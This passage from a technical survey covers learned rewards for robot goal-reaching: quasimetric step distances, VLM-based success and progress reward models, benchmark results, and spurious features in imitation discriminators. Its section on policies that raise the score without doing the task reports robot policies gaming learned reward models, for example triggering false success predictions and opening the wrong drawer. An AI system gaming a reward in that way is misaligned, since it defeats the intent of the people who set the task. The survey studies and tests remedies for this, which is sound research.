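The reward is still used in nearly the same form. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) trains a network to predict the number of steps between pairs of states from imagined runs, as LEXA does, and uses the negative of that prediction as the reward.

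## Distances that satisfy the triangle inequality

A network that learns step counts by regression fits each pair of states separately, so its estimates can be inconsistent. Suppose some recordings show the arm pushing the mug from the edge of the table to the middle in 10 steps, and others show it pushing the mug from the middle to the coaster in 10. In the only recording that runs from the edge to the coaster, the arm pushes the mug around the middle and takes 50 steps. Regression then gives distances of 10, 10 and 50, although the arm could push the mug from the edge to the coaster in 20 steps by going through the middle.

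The triangle inequality rules this out. For any three states,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C),

so the distance from the edge to the coaster can't exceed 20. The limit applies even if no recording contains both the edge and the coaster. An agent that follows such a distance can therefore join pieces of experience that it never saw together, which researchers call stitching.

The distance from one state to another must also be allowed to differ from the distance back. The arm can push the mug off the table in a few steps but can't bring it back from the floor. If the distance were symmetric, a recording of the fall would make the return to the table look just as short. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, is never negative and is 0 from a state to itself, but need not be symmetric.

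*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the lowest possible cost of travelling between states is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the lowest costs in some environment. Going through B is one way to get from A to C, so the lowest cost from A to C can't exceed the lowest cost from A to B plus the lowest cost from B to C. A particular policy's costs may violate this inequality, because the policy may be good at going from A to B and from B to C but bad at heading directly from A to C.

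A network can satisfy the inequality by construction. It first turns each state into a list of numbers, and a fixed formula then computes the distance between two lists x and y. One such formula is

d(x, y) = max(0, x₁ − y₁, x₂ − y₂, …).

For x = (3, 0) and y = (0, 1), the distance from x to y is 3 and the distance from y to x is 1. The triangle inequality holds because xᵢ − zᵢ is the sum of xᵢ − yᵢ, which is at most the distance from x to y, and yᵢ − zᵢ, which is at most the distance from y to z. It holds even for an untrained network, so the formula alone doesn't make the distances correct.

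### Pulling states apart

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), the method of Wang and colleagues, maximizes the average distance between random pairs of states while holding the distance across each recorded step to at most 1. It doesn't need distance labels for states that are many steps apart.

Suppose the recordings show a step from A to B and another from B to C. The constraints are d(A, B) ≤ 1 and d(B, C) ≤ 1, so the triangle inequality gives d(A, C) ≤ 2. Training pulls A and C apart until their distance is exactly 2, the correct step count. If the recordings also contain a three-step route from A to C, the shorter route still limits the distance to 2. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. If no recorded route leads from C back to A, nothing limits the distance from C to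 A, and training keeps increasing it. This is correct when there is no way back, as with a mug that has fallen on the floor.

They prove that this procedure finds the exact lowest costs if it can search all quasimetrics and the constraint holds at every possible step. A second theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible network can learn these costs with a small error, again with a constraint on each step. In practice, the program enforces the constraint only on average. The theorems also cover only the distances, not the policy trained on them.

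MountainCar, a task in which a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill, tests whether asymmetric distances help. The table gives scores for reaching nine states, scaled so that a planner that knows the true dynamics scores 100.

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| QRL | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelled goals | 22.1 |
| The same Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 85.5 |

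Asymmetry clearly helped, but Q-learning with a quasimetric network did as well as QRL. On this task, therefore, the network's form accounts for nearly all of the gain over ordinary Q-learning. The objective mattered more on simulated robot arms, where Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods. On the arms, QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the data that contrastive reinforcement learning needed.

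Wang and colleagues derive QRL for deterministic environments, because its constraint treats every recorded outcome as one the agent can choose. In the risky-route example from the previous section, one recorded success keeps the risky route's distance at 2, however many failures are also recorded. QRL therefore ranks the risky route above the safe three-step route, as a greedy policy does with regressed distances.

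QRL's estimates can be even more optimistic than regression's. If the robot hand is equally likely to turn the valve in 20 steps or in 150, regression on complete runs gives the average, 85, but QRL gives at most 20.

### Where QRL wins and loses

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates these strengths and weaknesses. It has 85 datasets from eight types of simulated environment. Each method learns from recordings without rewards, and the benchmark then measures how often its policy reaches five test goals. Some maze datasets contain only runs that cover at most four cells, so a policy has to join up to eight of them. Other mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end.

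The next table gives success rates in percent. GCIVL learns a value function by bootstrapping. HIQL uses the same kind of value function but has two levels of policy, one that picks intermediate goals and one that reaches them.

| Task | QRL | Contrastive | GCIVL | HIQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point in a large maze, long runs | 86 | 39 | 45 | 58 |
| Point in a large maze, short runs | 84 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
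| Point in a teleporter maze, long runs | 4 | 24 | 45 | 18 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze, long runs | 75 | 83 | 16 | 91 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze, camera images | 0 | 94 | 22 | 93 |
| Arm moving one cube | 5 | 19 | 53 | 15 |

The first two rows are strong evidence for stitching. QRL does almost as well with short runs as with long ones, while contrastive learning falls from 39% to 0%. With teleporters in a maze of the same size, QRL falls from 86% to 4%.

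Park and colleagues attribute this drop to optimism about lucky outcomes, and HIQL's score also drops. But GCIVL's value function should have the same bias, and GCIVL scored 45% both with and without teleporters, so optimism may be only part of the cause.

QRL's clear lead is also limited to the point mazes, and Park and colleagues list the reason as an open question. A point needs only a direction to move in, while a legged robot or an arm must also control many joints, so estimating the route well is a smaller part of the problem.

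### A distance that counts the risk of failure

Averaging over all runs, not just the successful ones, would account for risk, but Akella noted that the expected number of steps can then be infinite. A route with a 1% risk of a dead end would look as bad as one with a 90% risk.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, avoid this with the contrastive successor distance. It uses the future-state distribution that C-learning's classifier estimates, written here as p(g | s):

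d(s, g) = min log( p(g | g) / p(g | s) ).

The minimum is over all policies. The numerator is the discounted chance of being at the goal after starting there, and it makes the distance from the goal to itself 0. An ordinary contrastive critic doesn't have this property. For a given policy, the same quantity equals

−log E[γᴴ],

where H is the number of steps until the first arrival and γᴴ counts as 0 if the agent never arrives.

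Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the agent stays at the goal once it gets there, so that p(g | g) = 1.

| Route | Discounted chance of arrival | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky: 2 steps, succeeds with probability 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.99² = 0.098 | 2.32 |
| Safe: 3 steps, always succeeds | 0.99³ = 0.970 | 0.03 |

The safe route is much better. Each certain step adds −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so the risky route is as bad as a reliable route of 231 steps. The risky route would be better only if its success probability were above 0.99. The discount factor determines how many extra steps a given risk counts as. At γ = 0.9, a 90% chance of failure counts as only about 22. Choosing γ to make training stable therefore also determines how much risk the robot accepts.

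The triangle inequality holds here even when outcomes are random. An agent going from A to C can go to B first. The discounted probability of completing that plan is the product of the discounted probabilities for its two parts, and the best plan's probability is at least as high. Taking −log turns the product into a sum, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Myers and colleagues prove this for discrete states, though their experiments also use continuous ones. The distance is infinite if no policy can reach the goal. It also doesn't depend on how long the agent stays at the goal, so passing through counts as much as stopping there.

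Contrastive metric distillation (CMD) represents the contrastive critic as c(g) − d(s, a, g), where d is a quasimetric network and c depends only on the goal. After ordinary contrastive training, CMD discards c and chooses actions with a small d.

The definition takes the minimum distance over all policies, but the program uses contrastive learning, which estimates the distance for the policy that made the recordings. For a single policy that looks only at the current state and ignores the goal, the exact distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so imposing the inequality can't by itself turn a wandering policy's travel times into shortest-path times. It can still help the network estimate distances between states that no recording connects.

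On a small navigation task that required stitching, CMD reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. With a simulated four-legged robot in two versions of a large maze, it succeeded in 68% and 75% of attempts, compared with 49% and 54% for contrastive learning without the quasimetric. These comparisons used small networks. Park and colleagues' contrastive implementation later scored 74% and 79% on the same two versions, so much of CMD's advantage there may have come from a weak baseline.

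### Combining the two ideas

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces temporal metric distillation (TMD), which adds two constraints that should turn the recording policy's distance into the best possible one.

One constraint is that choosing an action takes no time, so the distance from a state s to the pair (s, a) must be 0. The triangle inequality then gives

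d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g)

for every action a. The state's distance to the goal therefore can't exceed that of its best action, even if the recording policy seldom took it.

The other constraint concerns what happens after the action:

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ E[exp(−d(s′, g))].

At the last step of the risky route, exp(−d) is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it enters the dead end. The right-hand side is therefore 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. This average includes the failures, whereas QRL would use only the successful step.

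Myers and colleagues prove that applying these constraints exactly and repeatedly leads to the optimal distance, even in random environments, if the recordings cover all states and actions. But the program only adds the constraints to the contrastive loss as penalties with a fixed weight of 0.01 or 0.1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network finds the best routes.

The table compares success rates on OGBench, with the HIQL figures taken from the benchmark's own results.

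| Task | TMD | QRL | Contrastive | GCIVL | HIQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, short runs | 37 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium maze, short runs | 69 | 18 | 36 | 12 | 88 |
| Four-legged robot, teleporter maze, random movement | 50 | 2 | 20 | 32 | 34 |
| Point, teleporter maze, short runs | 29 | 9 | 4 | 44 | 34 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images, long runs | 40 | 0 | 47 | 1 | 6 |

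TMD beats QRL in every row and contrastive learning in all but the last, so combining the two ideas usually helps. But the TMD paper leaves out HIQL, which does much better in the first two rows without a quasimetric. TMD also lost to GCIVL on a tabletop task with noisy recordings, by 20% to 26%.

Myers and colleagues tested TMD's components on the teleporter maze with a point agent. Success fell from 29% to 10% without the contrastive loss, to 13% without the constraint on choosing actions, and to 19% without the constraint on outcomes. Each component therefore contributes, although imitating the recorded actions scored 32% on this task.

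### Learning from longer jumps

TMD's constraint on outcomes passes information back one step at a time, which is slow when a goal is thousands of steps away. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replace the next state with a waypoint w that comes k steps later in the same recording. They train exp(−d((s, a), g)) towards γᵏ exp(−d(w, g)), drawing k at random and sometimes setting it to 1. The method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), keeps the constraint on choosing actions but drops the contrastive loss.

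The choice of waypoint had a large effect on a humanoid in a giant maze with short recordings:

| Waypoint | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| MQE's mixture of near and far | 26.5% |
| Uniformly random, 1 to 50 steps ahead | 17.8% |
| Always 50 steps ahead | 1.7% |
| Always the next state | 0% |

Zheng and colleagues call the result in this maze a tenfold improvement over the best earlier methods. It is about a fourfold improvement over the 6.3% in the TMD paper. They also built a maze 50% larger than the giant one, which can take 4,000 steps to cross. MQE, trained on runs of only 4 metres, was the only one of four methods to reach any goals there. HIQL was still better than MQE at manipulating objects from camera images.

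The drawback of jumping along a recording is that the target includes any detour the recording took on the way to the waypoint. MQE's theorem is correspondingly weaker than TMD's. It guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the one that made the recordings, but not that the new policy is optimal. The theorem applies only when a table stores every distance and the recordings cover every action in every state. MQE nevertheless performs better than TMD on the hardest mazes.

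MQE also worked on a real robot arm. Each training recording shows a single manipulation, such as putting a banana on a plate, while the test goals required up to four in a row. Two competing methods did about as well as MQE on single manipulations, but MQE's advantage grew as the goals required more of them. In the two hardest tests (moving four objects, and opening a drawer before putting a mushroom in it), only MQE and one competitor ever completed the whole task.

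*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) credits MQE with better performance on distant goals but warns that such methods need stronger assumptions than one-step bootstrapping and can suffer when the quasimetric structure doesn't fit the problem. *NFTR* (2026) asks less of the distance. It uses the difference

d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g)

to measure how much of a detour a waypoint w would be, and it weights the policy's training examples accordingly. The triangle inequality guarantees that this number is never negative, even before training. The distances need not match true travel times, but they still have to tell a small detour from a large one.

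## Success and progress models trained on many tasks

The classifiers and distances described so far learn from data for one task or one environment, so every new task needs new data. A newer approach is to train one model on videos of many tasks and robots and reuse it. The user writes an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster", and the model scores the robot's camera images against it. Most of these models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text from the web. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 such methods.

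VIP (2022) belongs to an earlier group of methods that used a goal image instead of an instruction. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as learning a representation of images in which the distance between the current image and the goal image can serve as the reward.

The newer models produce different outputs, which invented numbers for the mug illustrate:

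| Moment | Success | Progress | Steps left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug halfway to the coaster | No | 0.5 | 30 |
| Same position, but the arm moves half as fast | No | 0.5 | 60 |
| Mug on the coaster | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Mug knocked off again | No | 0.4 | 36 |

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that progress is harder to estimate than success, because the model has to place the current image within a longer task.

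### A success grade for the whole attempt

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained VLMs with 4 and 8 billion parameters to grade finished attempts, given an instruction and a video of the attempt. Grades range from 1 (nothing relevant to the goal has changed) to 5 (every requirement is met), and a 4 means that one minor requirement is missing. The robot receives the grade as its reward at the end of the attempt.

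They chose five grades over a yes-or-no answer after a test on three simulated tasks, where policies trained on a learned yes-or-no reward did much worse than those trained on learned grades. Policies trained on the simulator's true yes-or-no reward did well, so the problem was in learning the reward rather than in its having only two values.

Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. These are all successes, so the researchers made failures in two ways. They changed a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short before the task was finished. A VLM checked the resulting labels. The rest of the data comes from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts by robot policies, including natural failures.

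The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average error in grades, with and without the artificial failures.

| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error, but many of the test videos outside RoboArena contain failures made in the same way. It made no difference on RoboArena's natural failures. RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and the training data already included failures on that robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether artificial failures help with natural ones on other robots.

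On a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter model with a person who rewarded each success. They measured each success rate over 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

### A progress score for every frame

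A grade at the end doesn't show which part of an attempt went well. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM to score each frame of a video, using only that frame, earlier ones and the instruction. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is

pₜ = t/T,

so the sixth of eight frames has a target of 0.75. The network divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability for each. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target, and the average over the bins is the progress score.

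This target makes no sense for a failed attempt, whose last frame isn't 100% progress. Robometer therefore also learns from pairs of videos. If one video shows a success and the other a failure at the same task, the model has to pick the success, and nobody has to label the failure frame by frame. Other pairs combine videos of different tasks, or a demonstration with a copy in which part of the video runs backwards. A third output predicts success, with a target of 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for the others. The total loss is the sum

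L = L_progress + L_preference + L_success.

During reinforcement learning, the progress score provides a reward at every step and the success output ends the attempt.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. They tested how much each part contributed on videos from scenes outside the training data. They measured rank agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final scores put failed, partial and successful attempts in the right order and 0 if the scores' order is unrelated to the right one.

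| Training | Correlation with frame order | Rank agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Adding preferences and failure data doubled the rank agreement but hardly changed the correlation with frame order. That correlation was already high in a model that could barely separate good attempts from bad ones.

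On a real robot arm, Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, while RoboReward's smaller model raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with the RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave its highest grade when the arm picked up the wrong object, and this grade ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

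### The number of steps left

Ghasemipour and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter VLM to predict the remaining steps. It receives the current camera images oₜ and an instruction g. If the recording reaches the goal at step t′, training minimises

−log p(t′ − t | oₜ, g).

The average of the predicted distribution, d(oₜ, g), estimates the steps left. The idea is the same as in dynamical distance learning, but the model starts with knowledge from web data and the goal is an instruction. The reward is the drop in the estimate after each action:

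rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If a push reduces the estimate from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the mug slips back and the estimate returns to 40, the reward is −3, so pushing the mug back and forth earns little total reward. The attempt counts as a success when the estimate d falls below a small threshold. This worked much better than training the model to answer yes or no, a result that fits the RoboReward experiment.

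The researchers froze this model and let real robot arms practise pushing coloured blocks together. One person supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours. Success rose from about 63% to 87%, though practice added only 3% to the number of attempts in the demonstrations. The arms then practised pushing a toy banana, which was not in any of the training data, and success rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours. Success could fall again if training continued past its best point. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect the policy was over-optimising the reward, but did not establish the cause.

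Their training data also contained few failures, so the estimates, like dynamical distances, leave out the risk of never reaching the goal. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence avoid this problem by having people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step adds a penalty of 1, and a failed attempt adds a large extra penalty at the end. A network predicts the total penalty still to come, V, from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the possible totals into 201 bins and, like Robometer, trains with cross-entropy.

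The risky two-step route in the earlier example succeeds 10% of the time, so with a failure cost of 500 its V is about −450. The safe three-step route has a V of −3, so it now scores higher.

The program doesn't use V directly as a reward. It computes an advantage, which compares N recorded steps with what the network expected:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N.

Suppose V is −60 now and −45 ten steps later. The rewards over those ten steps sum to −10, so A = −10 − 45 + 60 = 5. This means the robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps. If A exceeds a threshold for the task, the policy's training input for that action includes the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce both kinds of action, but it always receives the positive label when it runs on the robot. Actions a person took to correct the robot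 also count as positive.

With this method, robots making espresso and folding varied laundry completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed about half as often. Some of the gain may come from the human corrections, but robots also successfully folded 50% more T-shirts per hour after two rounds without corrections. The network learned from people's judgments of success in every round, so these results don't show that it could replace those people.

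### How well the models judge attempts

The most direct way to test these models is to compare their outputs with human grades. On Lee and colleagues' benchmark, their larger model was off by 0.67 grades on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, the best-scoring general-purpose VLM. But the larger model's error varied widely, reaching 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot. In three simulated tasks, more accurate models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

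Many papers instead report how closely scores follow frame order in successful videos. *FIERCE* (2026), which predicts both progress and the risk of failure, reports a correlation of 0.96, against 0.94 for Robometer. A model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1.00. The measure can also rank a worse model above a better one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary VLM on a dataset with many failures. It reached a correlation of 0.73, higher than Robometer's 0.65 without fine-tuning, but its rank agreement was only 0.10, compared with Robometer's 0.44.

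*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) shuffles the frames before asking a VLM how complete the task is in each one. The shuffling is meant to keep the VLM from inferring progress from a frame's position in the input.

Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark in which progress often diverges from elapsed time. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and labeled progress drops when, for example, a placed object tips over. The next table compares some of the strongest models with elapsed time as a measure of progress. A "fall" is a moment when true progress drops. The last two columns give the share of falls that the model detected and the share of its reported falls that were real.

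| Model | Correlation with frame order | Rank agreement | Falls found | Reported falls that were real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue (predicts seconds left) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 51% | 15% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
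| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |

The best general-purpose VLMs now rank finished attempts better than the specialised models do. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. But it missed three quarters of the falls. When the researchers showed it two frames at a time instead of the whole video, it found 36% of the falls, but only 33% of the falls it reported were real.

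When failures are rare, most of the steps a model flags as failures can be false alarms. *FLORA* (2026), which introduced Flora-Rewarder, reports that the model detects 53% of the steps at which a robot fails, while no competitor detects more than 12%. It also flags about 11% of normal steps. If 50 of 1,000 steps were failures, it would flag about 27 of them and 105 normal steps, so only one flag in five would be correct. The flags are reliable enough to select doubtful recordings for a person to review, but not to penalize the robot at every step.

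Liang, Lin and colleagues measured false positives by counting the failed attempts that scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. They used failures that are easy to mistake for success, such as wiping with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. GPT-6.1 Sol, Flora-Rewarder and Robometer scored few of these failures that high, but three other models, including VLAC-Cut, did so for half or more. Yet VLAC-Cut had the best balance between missed setbacks and false alarms of any specialised model using one camera. A model's ability to detect setbacks therefore does little to predict whether it will accept a wrong result.

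### Elapsed time, near misses and hidden views

The target t/T is correct for a steady, successful demonstration, but training on it doesn't teach the network to distinguish progress from elapsed time. In one test video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Five of nine models gave lower scores after the accident, while two ended with higher scores than before it. Across attempts that stalled, went backwards or stayed unfinished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the models followed elapsed time more closely than true progress on most videos.

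Training on reversed videos teaches a model that progress scores can fall, but real setbacks rarely look like reversed successes. A mug that slips out of the gripper falls and bounces, whereas a reversed video of a lift shows the gripper lowering it gently. VLMs reported a fall in progress much more often than usual when the robot dropped an object. They reported one hardly more often than usual when the robot put an object down neatly in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction.

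Some failures aren't visible on camera. In one of Ghasemipour and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but none of the four cameras showed whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers had to add a small reward based on the simulator's own success signal. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that the robot had wrongly recorded as successes. The useful sensors depended on the task. Joint measurements revealed nearly all the failures to transfer an object but only some of the failed insertions, which also required a camera.

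In the benchmark of Liang, Lin and colleagues, over a third of single camera views did not fully show whether the task was done. None of the tested models could indicate that a view gave too little evidence to judge. Most models that compare two frames predicted progress even when the view showed nothing of the task.

Adding cameras helped if the model had a separate input for each one. The score in the table averages performance on rises and falls, and its maximum is 1.

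| Model | One camera | Several cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robo-Dopamine 3B | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SOLE-R1 8B | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Flora-Rewarder did not improve when it received all the views tiled into one image. The models that took each view as a separate input did better with a poor main view and two other views than with one good view alone.

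### Policies that raise the score without doing the task

Scoring errors that are tolerable when ranking videos become more serious when a policy trains on the scores. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a VLM, without further training, to reward a simulated robot for assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often predicted success too early, and the policy learned to trigger these false positives.

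Checking the true success rate easily reveals such a complete failure, but it would miss the problem that *CriticHack* documents. A policy was trained on Robometer's success score to make a simulated arm open the middle drawer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

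Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The overall figure was higher because the arm achieved almost nothing in most failures, which made them easy to distinguish from successes.

The paper explains the result with a formula for training with a penalty for departing from the initial policy. The ideal new policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of all attempts, even if it scores lower than success.

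The table applies the formula to the drawer task, with 1/β = 2 chosen for illustration, and assumes that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Predicted share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% |

After actual training, the first two shares were 27% and 25%. Both outcomes had grown at the expense of the low-scoring failures.

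RoboReward's larger model produced a similar increase in wrong-drawer failures. Both reward models had trained on mismatched instructions, but this did not prevent the problem. One likely reason is that Robometer's mismatched pairs usually show a different task, which is easier to reject than the right action on the wrong drawer. *CriticHack* recommends adding wrong-drawer failures to the training data, but did not test this.

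### Checking the reward before training

The formula suggests a way to test the reward model using only the initial policy. The user runs this policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and scores the attempts with the reward model. On the drawer task, the reward model fails if attempts on the wrong drawer score above the average for all attempts. When the robot mainly chooses between two objects, the user instead compares attempts on the wrong object with attempts on the correct one.

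This test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of *CriticHack*'s main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar decoy nearby. The test predicted a problem in only one of three arrangements, where Robometer training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two, decoy stacking disappeared. The test needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. It can only find mistakes that the initial policy makes and that someone has labeled, so it would miss an odd pose that the policy discovers later.

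In simulation, a program can repair this by returning every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position after each attempt, then re-rendering the images for Robometer. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit, because the drawer appears in its original position. In the stacking arrangement where the decoy had caused trouble, this raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated decoy stacks.

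The researchers also ran the drawer policies on a real arm after training them in simulation. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with other objects reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| True signal from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The repair removed most of the extra wrong-drawer failures without lowering success. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. Resetting the objects requires a simulator and a list of what the robot is supposed to move, so it can't correct the rewards of a robot that practises only in the real world.

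## Rewards that fit the examples but not the intention

When Robometer gives the wrong drawer a high score, a person can label the video as a failure. Other failures can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose the user's 80 photographs all show the mug on the coaster and the classifier scores them all correctly, but the user took every photograph with the same lamp on. "The mug is on the coaster" and "the lamp is on" then fit the photographs equally well. The photographs also don't show what the arm knocked over on the way. Even if the classifier is right about every image, the robot may never finish the task, depending on how the program turns the classifier's output into reward.

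### Irrelevant features

VICE can correct for some irrelevant features by itself. If every photograph shows the arm folded back, the policy may learn to fold the arm without touching the mug. Those states then become negatives, and the arm's pose stops counting as a sign of success. But the policy can't switch on the lamp. If the robot practises in daylight, no negative shows the lamp lit, so the lamp can still count as a sign of success.

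If the mug's position x and the lighting z vary independently, the odds of an ideal classifier are the product of two density ratios:

c/(1 − c) = p₊(x)/p₋(x) · p₊(z)/p₋(z).

As the policy gets better at placing the mug, the first ratio approaches 1 while the second stays the same, so the lighting accounts for more of the classifier's output.

How much this hurts depends on the reward formula. GAIL often uses −log(1 − c). Suppose this reward is 1.6 for a mug on the coaster and 0.22 for a mug beside it. If the lighting makes all the policy's images 1,000 times less likely among the examples, the two rewards fall to 0.004 and 0.0003, and the difference almost disappears. If the reward were the log-odds, an ideal classifier would give a difference of 2.8 with or without the lighting effect. But once a real network can separate the two sets by lighting, training does little to make it learn where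 the mug is.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this problem in simulated robot arms trained with GAIL on 100 human demonstrations per task. In a task where the arm had to lift a red cube, adding two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green, made GAIL fail. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognise a demonstration whatever the arm did. It scored its training demonstrations near 1 and 25 new ones below 0.5. GAIL did much better when the practice attempts started with the blocks in the same positions as in the demonstrations.

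Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten images of each demonstration and each attempt. The arm has hardly moved by then, so any difference between the two sets is irrelevant to the task. The discriminator maximises

G(demonstrations, attempts) − k · G(early demonstration images, early attempt images),

where G is its usual objective. The factor k is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early images correctly, and 0 otherwise. Whenever it can tell the early images apart, training therefore pushes it to unlearn whatever it is using.

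Both methods in the table also stop an attempt early once the discriminator's score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten steps. This keeps successful states rare among the negatives, which limits the penalty on success described under VICE. The table gives approximate rewards out of 200.

| Task | Random image changes in training | GAIL | TRAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting | Yes | 165 | 155 |
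| Lifting | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

When the extra blocks were present, TRAIL needed the random changes in brightness, cropping and rotation, but those changes alone were not enough to make GAIL succeed. TRAIL also solved the lifting task when the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour, and it matched the human demonstrators on two stacking tasks and an insertion task.

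A user who has only success photographs could get early images by photographing the untouched table in the same session. The robot's first image from each attempt would supply the other set. This should deal with the lamp, because it is visible before the task begins, but it can't remove a coincidence that appears only at the end, such as a handle that points left in every finished photograph. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead penalises the discriminator for relying on features whose link to the labels doesn't hold across the data.

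### Counterexamples that change one thing

The user needs images in which the two explanations disagree, such as the mug on the coaster in daylight, or an image labelled as a failure that shows the mug on the bare table under the lamp. More photographs of the mug on the coaster under the same lamp would not help, because they fit both explanations.

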